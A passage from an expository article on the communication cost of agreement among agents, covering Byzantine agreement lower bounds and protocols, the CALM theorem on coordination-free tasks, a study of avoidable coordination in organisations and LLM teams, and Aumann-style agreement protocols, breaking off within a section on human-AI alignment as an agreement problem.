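The faulty agents in this proof only drop messages and never lie, so the bound also covers failures much milder than lying, and signing messages to prevent forgery doesn't lower it. If agents can't sign messages, the number of messages needed also depends on the size of the team. Dolev and Reischuk show that it is at least *n*(*f* + 1)/4, which is 525 for 100 agents and 20 faults. If an agent communicated with only 20 others, all 20 could be faulty, and could act toward that agent as if the order were "stop" and toward everyone else as if it were "go".

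### Protocols that come close to the bound

Early protocols needed exponential communication. In 1992, Piotr Berman, Juan Garay and Kenneth Perry gave a protocol that uses O(*n*²) bits without signatures, provided that fewer than a third of the agents are faulty, which is the limit for any protocol without signatures. With signatures, agents can reach agreement if fewer than half are faulty, and Atsuki Momose and Ling Ren reduced the communication to a quadratic number of bits in *Optimal Communication Complexity of Authenticated Byzantine Agreement* (2020). *Byzantine Consensus is Θ(n²)* (2022) gives a protocol that matches the quadratic bound even when message delays are unpredictable until some unknown moment.

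Momose and Ren use threshold signatures, which combine many signatures into one short one, to tolerate nearly half the agents being faulty. The agents' keys must be related, so either a trusted party hands them out or the agents run another complicated protocol to create them. With ordinary signatures, an agent can prove that some correct agent supports a value only by showing *f* + 1 separate signatures. If every agent sends such a proof to every other, the number of bits grows as *n*³.

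Dufay and Wattenhofer (2026) showed in *Optimal Subcubic Byzantine Agreement with Plain PKI* that agents with ordinary signatures don't have to communicate this much. In the table, κ is the length of a signature. The table ignores constant and logarithmic factors, and its last column assumes 1,000 agents and 256-bit signatures.

| Signatures | Share of faulty agents | Growth in bits | For 1,000 agents |
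|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 1/3 | *n*² | 1 million |
| Threshold | Below 1/2 | κ*n*² | 256 million |
| Ordinary, earlier protocols | Below 1/2 | κ*n*³ | 256 billion |
| Ordinary, Dufay and Wattenhofer | Below 1/2 | κ^1.30 *n*^2.30 | 11 billion |

One of their ideas is to use accusations in place of missing signatures. Agents first send each other signed votes. An agent that receives too few votes to prove either value learns that the correct agents started with different values. Either answer is then allowed, so it votes "either". An agent may also sign an accusation against another agent it knows is faulty. Suppose two of five agents are faulty, and a proof contains a vote for 0 from the first agent, a vote for "either" from the second, and an accusation by the third against the fourth. Either the accuser or the accused must be faulty, so at most one of the two voters is faulty. If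 the first voter is correct, a correct agent started with 0. If the second is correct, any answer is allowed. In both cases, the agents may answer 0.

In the second part of the protocol, agents spread these proofs by dividing into groups and running smaller agreements within each group. Dufay and Wattenhofer based two of their proofs on a first draft by the AI model ChatGPT-6 Astra. Momose and Ren reach *n*² with ordinary signatures when the faulty share stays below half by a fixed margin, but nobody knows whether ordinary signatures are enough when nearly half the agents may be faulty.

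### Every agreement task pays

Dolev and Reischuk's proof depends on a correct agent that hears nothing and still has to give the right answer. Some tasks have much weaker requirements. In weak consensus, the agents have to answer with a particular value only if they are all correct and all start with that value. If there is any sign of a fault, they can choose a default answer. An agent that hears nothing knows that something has gone wrong, so it can choose the default, and so can everyone else.

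*All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* proves that even this task takes at least *f*²/32 messages, which is 200 for 80 faults, compared with more than 1,600 for broadcast. The proof cuts off two groups of *f*/4 agents, B and C, at different times. Once a group is cut off, its members ignore all messages from outside it. If the correct agents send few messages, most members of each group miss only a few, so the swap that made Carol correct works for them too, and they must give the same answer as the correct agents.

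Suppose all agents start with 0, and the default answer, which they give when both groups are cut off from the start, is 1. If nobody is cut off, they must answer 0. So there is some round at which cutting off both groups still leads to the answer 1, while cutting them off one round later leads to 0. Now suppose C is cut off at that round and B one round later. Neither group can tell whether the other was cut off at the same time or a round apart, because the difference would show only in later messages from outside, which it ignores. C therefore answers 1 and B answers 0, and the correct agents can't match both.

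Any other nontrivial agreement task that agents can solve can be turned into weak consensus without extra messages, so it needs at least as many messages as weak consensus does. A task is trivial if some answer is always allowed, because agents can then give that answer without communicating. This minimum doesn't apply to many useful tasks, because they don't require the agents to settle on one answer.

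### Randomised protocols

The swap in Dolev and Reischuk's proof works because a deterministic protocol fixes in advance who will send messages to Carol. An adversary has a harder time when it can't predict the senders. Suppose a million agents, of whom at most 200,000 are faulty, draw a committee of 100 at random. The committee reaches agreement using signatures, each member sends the result to every agent, and every agent follows the majority. The chance that half or more of the committee is faulty is less than one in a billion. This takes about 100 million messages, while a deterministic protocol needs more than 10 billion.

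The saving depends on what the adversary can do. If it can find out who is on the committee and take over those agents before they send the result, the method fails. Valerie King and Jared Saia, whose protocol was the first to need less than quadratic communication, accepted a small chance of error and assumed that agents can erase data, so that an adversary that later takes over an agent can't recover what was erased. Algorand, a blockchain system, uses cryptography to form its committees and assumes that an adversary that takes over an agent can't withdraw messages the agent has already sent.

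*Communication Complexity of Byzantine Agreement, Revisited* (2018) shows that an assumption like Algorand's is necessary. If the adversary can watch an agent send a message, take the agent over and delete the message before it arrives, randomised protocols also need a number of messages proportional to *f*² on average. The paper lists other assumptions used by protocols that send few messages, such as the puzzles that computers solve in Bitcoin.

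Randomness also saves time. Deterministic protocols need at least *f* + 1 rounds in the worst case to tolerate *f* faults, or 21 rounds for 20 faults, while some randomised protocols finish in a constant number of rounds on average.

### Fixing the outcome and telling everyone

In Dolev and Reischuk's proof, agreement fails because one agent has received no messages. The proof therefore leaves open whether quadratic communication is needed to reach a decision or only to make sure every agent learns it. Lewis-Pye (2026) separates these two tasks in *Reaching Univalency with Subquadratic Communication*. A protocol has reached univalency when only one decision is still possible, whatever the faulty agents do next, even if no agent knows yet what it is. Lewis-Pye proves that a deterministic protocol can reach univalency with O(*n* log *n*) bits of communication.

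To show this, he relaxes the task so that a small fraction ε of the agents may give the wrong answer even though they are not faulty. For 100 agents with ε = 0.1, his protocol tolerates up to 23 faults. With 20 faults, at least 71 of the 80 non-faulty agents end up with the same value. If every agent then sends its value to all the others, each non-faulty agent receives that value at least 71 times out of 100 and adopts it. This last exchange takes 9,900 messages, but it can't change the outcome.

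The protocol is a version of the one by Berman, Garay and Perry that uses less communication. With 100 agents and 20 faults, the original works as follows. Every agent sends its value to everyone. An agent that gets the same value from at least 80 agents sends it to everyone again. An agent that gets a value from at least 80 agents in this second exchange adopts it and is certain of it. An agent that gets a value from 21 to 79 agents adopts it without being certain, and any other agent keeps its own. When a correct agent is certain, at least 60 of the agents that sent it the value are correct and sent the same value to everyone, so all correct agents adopt it.

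If nobody is certain, the agents need a way to break the tie. They could follow a leader, and with 21 leaders in turn, at least one would be correct. Berman and colleagues instead split the team into two halves, at least one of which has no larger a share of faulty agents than the whole team. Each half in turn runs the same method and tells everyone its result, and agents that aren't certain adopt it. Once the half with few enough faults has done this, all correct agents share a value and keep it. The exchanges in the full team take a number of bits proportional to *n*². Those in the two halves together take half as many, those in the four quarters take a quarter as many, and so on, so the total is at most twice the number for the full team's exchanges.

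Lewis-Pye has each agent hear from a fixed number of others, however large the team, instead of from everyone. Communication at each stage is proportional to *n*, and there are about log₂ *n* stages. A few agents will get unrepresentative samples and may end up with the wrong value, which the relaxed task permits.

If the agents choose their samples at random, the protocol is randomised, but Lewis-Pye removes the randomness with a counting argument. In a given exchange, each agent is either faulty, correct with a 0, or correct with a 1, so there are at most 3ⁿ situations. (Some exchanges have a fourth possibility, but the argument is the same.) With large enough samples, the chance that a random sampling plan gives misleading samples to too many agents in any one situation is below 3⁻ⁿ. The chance that it fails in at least one situation is therefore below one, so some plan works in all of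 them. The agents can agree on that plan in advance, and it works even if an adversary knows it and chooses which agents to make faulty as the protocol runs.

The argument shows that a good plan exists but doesn't construct one, and its constants are large. For ε = 0.1, the estimates in the proof require each agent to hear from tens of thousands of others, which saves no communication in a team of a hundred or even a thousand. The result matters because it shows where the communication cost comes from.

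The quadratic number of messages comes from the need to inform every correct agent. Lewis-Pye uses the same swap as Dolev and Reischuk to show that any deterministic protocol in which every correct agent is guaranteed to receive at least one message, whatever its content, needs a number of messages at least proportional to *n* + *f*². An agent that only a few others contact may receive nothing if those few are faulty.

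With signatures, the agents can settle the outcome using even fewer bits, O(*f* log *f*). A committee of 86 agents is enough for 20 faults with ε = 0.1, however large the team. The committee runs the relaxed protocol, and each member signs its result and sends it to one agent. Anyone who collects 66 of the signed results can determine the outcome by majority. Even if the recipient is faulty, the correct committee members together hold that many.

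Some blockchain systems divide the work in a similar way. For each block of transactions, they collect *f* + 1 signed receipts, which prove that at least one correct agent has the block and can supply it on request. The agents then only need to agree on the receipts, and they can do so before all of them have the block.

Lewis-Pye also proves that fixing the outcome takes at least on the order of *f* messages, so only a logarithmic factor separates the bounds. His protocols require that messages arrive within a known time and that fewer than a third of the agents taking part are faulty. He leaves open whether the outcome can also be fixed with few messages when delays are unpredictable, or when between a third and a half of the agents are faulty and all can sign their messages.

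## Tasks that can be done without coordination

Dolev and Reischuk's bound applies when every agent must learn the same decision. In many other tasks, each agent can announce results as it finds them, and nothing it hears later will prove them wrong. The agents still send each other data, but they never have to wait to confirm that they have heard from everyone.

### Sending data and coordinating

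*Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) uses finding deadlocks in a distributed database as an example of a task that needs no coordination. A transaction locks the records it is changing, so transaction 1 may wait for a lock that transaction 3 holds while 3 waits for a lock that 1 holds, and neither can continue. If the records are on several machines, one machine may detect only that 1 waits for 3, and another only that 3 waits for 1. The machines send each other the waits they detect, and any machine that finds a closed loop can report a deadlock immediately, because further messages can reveal more deadlocks but can't undo this one.

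The other job is garbage collection, which frees memory that a program can no longer use. A program can use an object only if a chain of references leads to it from a fixed starting point, the root. Suppose machine 3 stores object 4 and has no record of such a chain. Other machines may hold the references from the root to object 1, from object 1 to object 3 and from object 3 to object 4. In that case, freeing object 4 would destroy something the program can still use. Machine 3 must therefore check with every other machine that no more references exist before it frees the object.

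Detecting a deadlock and freeing unused objects in memory both involve sending parts of a graph between machines. The two tasks differ when one machine already has all the data. That machine can announce a deadlock without receiving any messages, but it can't free an object until it hears from the other machines, because it doesn't know that they hold no further references to the object. Coordination is the communication a task needs no matter how the data is distributed.

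A task that needs no coordination, such as deadlock detection, can still need a lot of communication. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a list of items from a catalogue of *n*, and there are two transactions for each item. If an item is on Alice's list, her machine records that the first transaction waits for the second. If it is on Bob's list, his machine records that the second waits for the first. There is a deadlock exactly when the lists share an item, so detecting one takes a number of bits proportional to *n*. Garbage collection does need coordination, but a machine that holds every reference needs only one short message from each of the others before it can collect garbage.

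### The CALM theorem

In 2010, Joseph Hellerstein conjectured that a simple property separates the two kinds of task. Ameloot, Neven and Van den Bussche (2010), in *Relational transducers for declarative networking*, made the conjecture precise and proved it. The result is now called the CALM theorem, for "consistency as logical monotonicity". A task is monotone if new input only adds to earlier conclusions and never withdraws them. If *Q*(*I*) is the set of right conclusions from a set of facts *I*, this means

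$$I \subseteq J \;\Rightarrow\; Q(I) \subseteq Q(J)$$

Finding deadlocks is monotone because every loop in *I* is also in the larger set *J*, but finding garbage is not monotone because an extra reference can make an unreachable object reachable.

In the model that Ameloot and colleagues use, each agent starts with some of the facts. Every message eventually arrives, but it can take any length of time, and agents can't retract what they have announced. A program is consistent if, for a given input, the agents' announcements together give the same answer for every network, every division of the facts and every order of delivery. It is coordination-free if, for every input, at least one division of the facts lets the agents produce the whole answer without reading any messages. They prove that a task has a consistent, coordination-free program exactly when it is monotone.

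One direction of the proof gives a program for any monotone task. Each agent sends its facts to its neighbours, passes on every fact it receives, and keeps announcing whatever follows from the facts it has so far. Because the task is monotone, these announcements are never wrong. Every fact eventually reaches every agent, so the agents eventually announce the whole answer. The program is coordination-free because agents that start with all the facts announce the whole answer immediately.

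The other direction of the proof shows that no such program exists for a task like garbage collection. Suppose one did, and take a set of references in which object 4 is garbage. Then the references can be divided between two machines so that they announce all the garbage without reading a message. Now add references that make object 4 reachable, and give them all to the machine that didn't announce object 4. The machine that did has the same data as before and has read nothing, so it announces object 4 again, which is now wrong. As in the proof about Carol, an agent makes a mistake because it can't tell two situations apart. The same argument applies to any conclusion that extra facts could overturn.

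Ameloot and colleagues also show that agents need a list of everyone in the network to do the remaining tasks. Suppose the agents want to establish that none of them has an order for a certain connector. Each agent without an order sends its name to all the others, and an agent announces the result once it has every name on the list. The tasks that agents can do without such a list are exactly the monotone ones.

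Which tasks count as coordination-free depends on the model. In *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014), agents broadcast their messages in synchronized rounds, and some non-monotone tasks count as coordination-free too. Synchronized rounds already provide some coordination, because an agent knows at the end of a round that no more messages from that round will come.

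Knowing how the data was divided also helps. *Weak Forms of Monotonicity and Coordination-Freeness* (Zinn, 2012) considers a rule under which each object has a home machine that stores every reference to or from it, and each machine can check which references it would store. If the home machine has no reference to an object, there is none. Under this rule, even garbage collection is coordination-free by the definition above. A machine can stop once it has every reference to or from any object it has encountered. The remaining references connect only objects it hasn't encountered, so they can't lead to object 4.

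*A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (Li and Lee, 2025) proves a version of the theorem that doesn't rely on database queries. In this version, the designer defines when one output counts as an extension of another, and that choice can determine whether a task needs coordination.

### An election with three voters

In *Complete CALM*, Hellerstein (2026) works through an election in which three voters choose between candidates *a* and *b*. Each voter can cast one ballot and can't change it, and a registrar announces results as the ballots arrive.

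If the first two ballots are both for *a*, the registrar can announce that *a* has won, because the third can't change the majority. If the first two are split, the registrar can announce "no majority yet". When the third ballot elects *a* or *b*, that result adds to the earlier announcement without contradicting it, so the task is monotone.

Now suppose every announcement must be final, so the registrar would have to say "no winner" instead. This isn't safe while the third ballot is missing, because that ballot would give one of the candidates a majority.

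| Ballots from voters 1, 2 and 3 | Who can still win | Safe if later results may add to it | Safe if it must be final |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, –, – | *a* or *b* | "No majority yet" | Nothing |
| *a*, *b*, – | *a* or *b* | "No majority yet" | Nothing |
| *a*, *a*, – | *a* | "*a* wins" | "*a* wins" |
| *a*, *b*, *b* | *b* | "*b* wins" | "*b* wins" |

The registrar can safely declare "no winner" only after closing the polls, when the third ballot no longer counts. Otherwise the registrar may wait forever for a voter who has gone home.

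### Commitments

Closing the polls is what Hellerstein calls a commitment. He describes a task as a table in which each row pairs an input with a permitted output. Rows drop out as the agents work. New input removes some of them. For example, once voter 1 has voted for *a*, every row in which voter 1 chose *b* is impossible. Agents can also remove rows by their own decisions. A decision is a commitment if it rules out outputs and no output still permitted for the same input extends them. Closing the polls after a split removes the row in which the last ballot elects *a* and the row in which it elects *b*, and no output still permitted for either input extends the one removed. An announcement needs no commitment if every output that is still possible extends it.

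If there is only one registrar, it can close the polls without coordination. With two, one might close them and announce "no winner" while the other accepts the last ballot and announces that *a* has won. Giving only one of them the right to close the polls avoids this. Otherwise they have to agree first, which can take a lot of communication if registrars may fail.

The original theorem covers tasks that have one right answer for each input. When agents divide up work, there are often several. If robots 3 and 6 can both reach a location, either may go. Hellerstein's extended criterion, lifted monotonicity, has two requirements:

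- If an output is permitted now, then whatever further input arrives, some permitted output must extend it.
- If several outputs are permitted for the same input, some permitted output must extend all of them.

If *P*(*i*) is the set of outputs permitted for input *i*, the two requirements together are

$$i \preceq j,\;\; X \subseteq P(i) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{some } u \in P(j) \text{ extends every output in } X$$

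where *i* ⪯ *j* means that *j* contains all the input in *i* and possibly more, and *X* is any finite, non-empty set of outputs. Hellerstein proves that agents can always reconcile what they have announced, without any commitment, exactly when the task meets this condition.

A tool that maps the routes through a network needs no coordination if it may report any part of what it has found, because two partial maps always combine into a larger one. Assigning robots to a job does need coordination when only one may go, because "robot 3 goes" and "robot 6 goes" are both permitted but can't be combined. A task with several right answers can therefore need coordination. Hellerstein finds three common kinds of output that require a commitment, which are those that put simultaneous events in order, choose among competing values, or rule out an input before it arrives.

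### Where coordination belongs

Commitments also show which part of a system should coordinate. Suppose several copies of a database receive two updates, one setting a price to 5 and the other to 6. If the copies apply them in different orders, they end up with different prices. The usual remedy is a shared log that puts all updates in one order for every copy to follow. Choosing an order is itself non-monotone, but Hellerstein's explanation is that the log makes all the commitments. Each copy reads a log that only gets longer and never has to withdraw an answer, so the copies don't need locks of their own. The log can also order updates unnecessarily, such as two updates to different products when customers see only the resulting prices.

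Designers can also make more of a task monotone. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe an online shopping cart with copies on several servers. If messages to add and remove the same item reach the servers in different orders, the servers may disagree about what is in the cart. Each server can instead keep one list of additions and another of removals, both of which only grow. Shopping then needs no coordination, but checkout still does, because an update may arrive after the checkout message. To avoid this, the customer's browser can list all its earlier updates in the checkout message, and each server waits until it has them. The browser can do this alone because all the updates come from it.

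### How much organisational work needs coordination

*When Coordination Is Avoidable* (Ju, 2026) uses monotonicity to estimate how much organisations could save by coordinating only where they must. It starts from three kinds of dependence that the organisation theorist James Thompson described in 1967. In pooled work, people produce separate parts of a whole, such as market reports for different regions. In sequential work, each person passes their output to the next. In reciprocal work, people adjust to one another.

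Ju proves that pooled work is monotone, and that sequential work is too if each message arrives after the ones it depends on. These results depend heavily on the definitions, since work counts as pooled only if each part is monotone and the parts always combine. A task with feedback stays monotone if the feedback only adds to earlier output, but not if it can overturn that output.

To classify real workflows, Ju asked five questions:

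1. Do the parts draw on a shared, limited pool?
2. Does the result require that something be absent?
3. Can one agent's output make another's wrong when it was acceptable before?
4. Does correctness depend on the specific content of another agent's output?
5. Can all the outputs always be combined validly?

The workflow is non-monotone if the answer to any of questions 1 to 4 is yes. It is monotone if those four answers are no and the answer to question 5 is yes.

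Ju applied these questions to 65 team workflows from a standard catalogue of business processes. Of these, 39 need no coordination, nine need only messages in the right order, and 17 are non-monotone. All 17 divide up a limited resource such as a budget, staff or production time.

Let *f* be the non-monotone share of tasks and *c* the cost of a coordinated task relative to the same task without coordination. If an organisation coordinates every task, the share of its total spending that it could avoid is

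$$T = \frac{(1-f)(c-1)}{c}$$

If each of the 65 workflows uses one unit of resources without coordination and 2.3 units with it, coordinating all of them uses 149.5 units. Coordinating only 17 of them lowers the total to 48 + 39.1 = 87.1 units, a 42% reduction.

Ju measured *c* by having teams of language models do ten tasks with and without an orchestrator, an extra model that plans the work and reconciles the results. Teams with an orchestrator used 2.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens as teams without one. Without an orchestrator, teams went over the shared limit in all 120 runs of the four resource-allocation tasks, but they succeeded in 90% to 100% of runs on pooled tasks and 60% to 100% on sequential ones, depending on the task and the model.

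Ju then had a language model classify 13,417 tasks from O\*NET, a US database of what people do in each occupation. The model labelled 42% of them monotone.

| Tasks | Non-monotone share *f* | Avoidable if *c* = 2.3 | Avoidable if *c* = 4.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 team workflows | 26% | 42% | 57% |
| 13,417 occupational tasks | 59% | 24% | 32% |

The 24% comes from rounding *f* down to 0.58, and the exact share gives 23%.

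Ju calls these figures upper bounds because the formula assumes that organisations coordinate every task equally. Many organisations use routines or fixed rules for simple work and save meetings for harder cases. The criterion also covers only correctness. Four people who write sections of a report separately may produce a valid report that repeats itself, changes style or arrives late.

The highest value of the cost ratio *c*, 4.4, comes from scheduling production, which is non-monotone, but all the savings come from monotone tasks. On average, coordination multiplied token use by about 2.9 on the monotone tasks and 3.5 on the others. With these separate averages, the avoidable shares are about 46% and 24%. Both averages come from ten small simulated tasks, not from deployed teams.

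The labels are a bigger source of doubt, because they are Ju's judgements. Question 4, taken literally, would make most sequential workflows non-monotone. In the simulated product review, the market assessment is valid only if it refers to the technical findings. Yet Ju counts nine sequential workflows as monotone, including several with an approval or review stage, such as paying suppliers and filing regulatory documents. A reviewer who can send work back can overturn earlier output, which makes the workflow non-monotone by Ju's rule. According to Ju, counting every borderline workflow as non-monotone lowers the monotone share from 74% to 60%, and the formula then gives an avoidable share of 34% to 46%. That range seems inconsistent with Ju's statement elsewhere that borderline cases already count as non-monotone.

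The labels also depend on how one describes the work. When Ju described ten of the workflows in a different but reasonable way, three changed category. Two became monotone when the organisation divided the resource in advance, by giving each division its own budget or each region its own technicians. But dividing the resource is a commitment that moves the coordination earlier, and afterwards one division can't use money that another leaves unspent.

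The same problems affect the O\*NET figures. The language model's labels matched Ju's on 62 of the 65 workflows, and the other three were workflows that Ju labelled monotone and the model labelled non-monotone. This shows that the model can reproduce Ju's judgements, but not that those judgements are right. The O\*NET entries also describe what one worker does, so the model had to make assumptions about how a team would divide the work.

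Ju's theorem also assumes that an agent always produces the same output from the same input. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a language model's output is a random sample, and that messages in ordinary language can change in meaning as agents pass them on. A team of language models can therefore get a monotone task wrong even though no member needs to wait for the others.

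## Bringing agents with different beliefs to the same estimate

Agents working on a monotone task never have to withdraw what they have announced, but agents estimating a probability may have to revise their estimates, because new evidence can raise or lower them. Two agents with different evidence usually start with different estimates. They can often agree on an estimate with far less communication than it would take to share all their evidence, though the estimate they agree on may be poor.

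### Aumann's theorem

The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two rational agents' current estimates of some quantity are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal, so the agents can't agree to disagree. The theorem assumes a common prior, meaning that the agents agreed on the probability of every possibility before either saw any private evidence. It also assumes that they are Bayesian, meaning that they update these probabilities exactly as the rules of probability require.

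To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's estimate is *p* and Bob's is *q*. In every situation that their common knowledge leaves open, Alice's estimate is *p*, whatever her evidence, so the average of the quantity over all these situations is *p*. The same reasoning with Bob's evidence gives *q*, so *p* = *q*. Neither agent needs to know the other's evidence.

Agents can reach the same estimate by taking turns announcing their current estimates. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that this always ends in agreement if the number of possible situations is finite. This example follows one of theirs. One of nine machines is faulty, and each is equally likely to be the one. Only machines 3 and 4 are under warranty, and Alice and Bob want to estimate the probability that the warranty covers the repair. Alice's sensor shows whether the fault is in machines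 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob's shows whether it is in machines 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Both know how both sensors work. The fault is in machine 1, so Alice starts with an estimate of 1/3 and Bob with 1/2.

| Announcement | What it rules out | Machines that an onlooker still thinks possible |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where she would have said 0 | 1–6 |
| Bob: 1/2 | 5 and 6, where he would have said 0 | 1–4 |
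| Alice: 1/3 | 4, where she would have said 1 | 1–3 |
| Bob: 1/3 | Nothing more | 1–3 |

Alice's second announcement repeats her first, but only the second changes Bob's estimate. This is because if the fault had been in machine 4, she would have learned that from Bob's estimate of 1/2 and announced 1.

Suppose Bob puts the chance of some event at 5%, and Alice hears this and says 90%. Aaronson points out in *The Complexity of Agreement* that Alice should then expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, rather than somewhere in between. It may be higher or lower, depending on what else he knows. Conversations between people rarely go this way.

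### How long the conversation lasts

Aaronson found that honest, rational people can reach approximate agreement in a reasonable amount of time, contrary to his initial conjecture. He defines agreement between two agents as having estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1 that differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ under their common prior. They need at most 1/(δε²) announcements, or 1,000 when ε = δ = 0.1, however much evidence each of them has. By contrast, if the quantity is a random function of two *n*-bit inputs, the agents must exchange a number of bits proportional to *n* to estimate its true value to within 0.1.

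The proof shows that every lasting disagreement uses up part of a limited supply of error. Let *f* be the quantity, *a* the estimate that Alice announces, and *b* Bob's estimate after he has heard it. Bob now knows everything that her announcement reveals, as well as his own evidence, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-b)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f-a)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(b-a)^2\big]$$

where 𝔼 is the average over the common prior. The mean squared error of Bob's new estimate is therefore lower than that of Alice's by the mean squared gap between them. If the gap is larger than ε with probability at least δ, the error falls by more than δε², which is 0.001 in the example. Bob then announces his estimate, and the same equation applies to Alice. The error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so there can be at most 1,000 such steps. In fact, a Bayesian estimate of a quantity between 0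 and 1 never has a mean squared error above 1/4, so the same argument gives 250.

Sending an exact estimate could take endlessly many digits, but Aaronson shows that two bits per message are enough. The agents imagine an onlooker who shares their prior and hears every message but has no evidence. Both can work out the onlooker's estimate, so each agent only says whether its own estimate is clearly higher, clearly lower or neither. The number of messages still grows as 1/(δε²), with a constant of 3,072 that Aaronson didn't try to reduce. For ε = δ = 0.1, the upper bound is therefore about 3 million messages, or 6 million bits. Agents with less evidence than that would have a lower upper bound if they sent all of it.

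Taking turns isn't always the best protocol. In one of Aaronson's constructions, the agents hold random signs, +1 or −1, and the quantity depends on a chain of products, each multiplying one of Alice's signs by a neighbouring sign of Bob's. Each announcement reveals one more sign, which settles the current disagreement but lets the other agent work out the next product, creating a new disagreement of the same size. Agreeing this way takes nearly 1/ε² announcements. Instead, each agent can send a single message containing its first few signs, with later signs replaced by random ones more and more often. The many small disagreements that remain have random directions and mostly cancel out. For δ = 0.1, 24 bits from each agent are enough, however small ε is.

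This protocol is short because the agents never mention most of their evidence. Aaronson's best lower bound for all protocols is only proportional to log(1/ε), and he left open whether any task requires a number of bits that grows as a power of 1/ε.

A team of *N* agents with a common prior needs on the order of *Nd*²/(δε²) messages for each pair to agree, where *d* is the largest number of links a message must cross to get from one agent to another. With ε = δ = 0.1, sixteen agents who all communicate through one of them have *d* = 2 and need on the order of 64,000 messages. If they instead pass messages one way around a ring, *d* is 15 and they need on the order of 3.6 million.

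Computation is a bigger obstacle than communication. When the evidence is *n* bits long, a perfect Bayesian must track the probabilities of up to 2ⁿ situations. Aaronson gives a method in which agents with limited computing power imitate perfect Bayesians by drawing random samples. The number of steps doesn't depend on *n*, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and that exponent is already on the order of a billion for ε = δ = 0.1. He says the method is not practical.

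### Agreeing on a poor estimate

Aaronson's bound concerns only whether the agents agree. In the task of matching a delivered connector to an order, suppose the ordered and delivered types are independent, with each of the eight types equally likely. Alice and Bob then each put the chance of a match at 1/8, so they agree before either has sent anything. They could go on announcing 1/8 forever without learning whether the types match, but they could find out for certain by exchanging four bits.

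The equation for squared error guarantees that the shared estimate is on average at least as accurate as either agent's first estimate. Here it is no more accurate, because each agent's evidence is useless without the other's.

Evidence can also overlap. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) describes a patient who takes several tests for a disease. If two tests tend to give false positives together, the second adds little to the first. If they detect different subtypes of the disease, they complement each other.

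Rafael Frongillo, Eric Neyman and Bo Waggoner proved that agreement does imply accuracy if the agents' evidence overlaps in a particular way, called rectangle substitutes. The pairs of inputs consistent with a conversation always form a rectangle. Within every rectangle, learning Bob's evidence must reduce mean squared error no more for someone who already has Alice's evidence than for an onlooker who has neither, and the same must hold with the agents swapped.

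Suppose the agents' estimates are equal and this is common knowledge. Whatever evidence Bob might have, his estimate is the same as the onlooker's, so his evidence would not improve the onlooker's estimate. By the condition, it would not improve Alice's either, so she already has the estimate she would reach with all the evidence. Frongillo and his co-authors also showed that, under this condition, agents who nearly agree are nearly accurate. The connector task fails the condition because Bob's evidence would not improve the onlooker's estimate but would give Alice the answer.

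The condition holds when the quantity is a sum of independent parts. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a random bit, *x* and *y*, and the quantity is (2*x* + *y*)/3. If *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, Alice's first estimate is 5/6 and Bob's is 1/3. Alice announces 5/6, from which Bob learns that *x* = 1, so he announces 2/3. Alice learns from this that *y* = 0, and both now have the exact value. Aaronson uses this quantity to show that both agents must sometimes speak. If only Alice spoke, Bob would know the value, but her estimate would still be off by 1/6.

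### Agreement without Bayesian agents

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces Bayesian reasoning with a condition that real systems can meet. In its example, a doctor and a machine learning model see different information about each patient. The model predicts an outcome, the doctor responds with another prediction, and they continue until their predictions are within ε of each other. They then see the actual outcome, and the next day they repeat the process with another patient.

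Collina and colleagues call their condition conversation calibration. It requires that, across all the days when the doctor said 40% in some round and the model answered 70% in the next, the outcome occurs 70% of the time. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers and every round. Bayesian agents with a correct prior meet this condition, but agents can also meet it without a prior. Their paper gives an efficient method for turning any predictive model into one that approximately meets the condition, whoever the other party is.

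If both parties satisfy the condition, they agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds on at least a 1 − δ fraction of days over a long enough run. This is Aaronson's bound with a fraction of days in place of a probability. On those days, the final predictions have a lower squared error than either party's first predictions, and longer conversations bring larger improvements.

The parties can also announce only the action each thinks best, such as a treatment. They agree when each thinks the other's choice is at most ε worse than its own. This takes at most 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 for ε = δ = 0.1, even if there are many possible outcomes. The parties can agree on a bad action, and in some cooperative games agreement alone earns little reward. With more than two parties, it is enough for one of them to be calibrated with each of the others separately. The number of times each party must speak doesn't grow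 with the size of the group.

These guarantees depend on a long series of similar cases with known outcomes, so they provide little assurance about a single unusual decision. Both the model and the doctor must be calibrated, and so must a language model that takes the doctor's place and reports probabilities.

The connector task is as hard here as it was for Bayesian agents. Two parties who always say 1/8 are perfectly calibrated and agree at once. In 2025 some of the same researchers gave a condition, weak learnability, that excludes such cases. Roughly, if a rule that uses both parties' information beats a constant guess, some rule that uses only one party's must too, at least slightly. So if the parties could still improve by combining what they know, at least one of them can find an improvement alone, and the conversation doesn't stall. The connector task fails this condition because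 a rule that uses both types is always right, but no rule that uses only one beats a constant guess.

### Agreeing on several objectives without a common prior

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) treats the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values as an agreement task. There are *N* agents, some human and some AI, and *M* objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to every possible state, for example a user's request together with the system's response. For every objective, each pair of agents must have expected scores within ε of each other with probability more than 1 − δ.

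Nayebi doesn't assume a common prior. For two agents with one prior each, the distance ν between their priors is the sum of the differences between the probabilities that they give to each state. The agents exchange expected scores until their remaining beliefs could all have come from a single prior. They then adopt that prior and continue with Aaronson's protocol. With *D* states per objective, the number of messages is at most on the order of

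$$M N^2 D + \frac{M^3 N^7}{\varepsilon^2 \delta^2}$$

The first term bounds the number of messages needed to reach a common prior. For each objective, an agent can narrow down the *D* states fewer than *D* times, so the team can do this fewer than *ND* times, and each narrowing takes up to about *N* messages. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe a state, *D* is about a billion. For ten agents with five objectives, the bound for this stage is then on the order of 500 billion messages.

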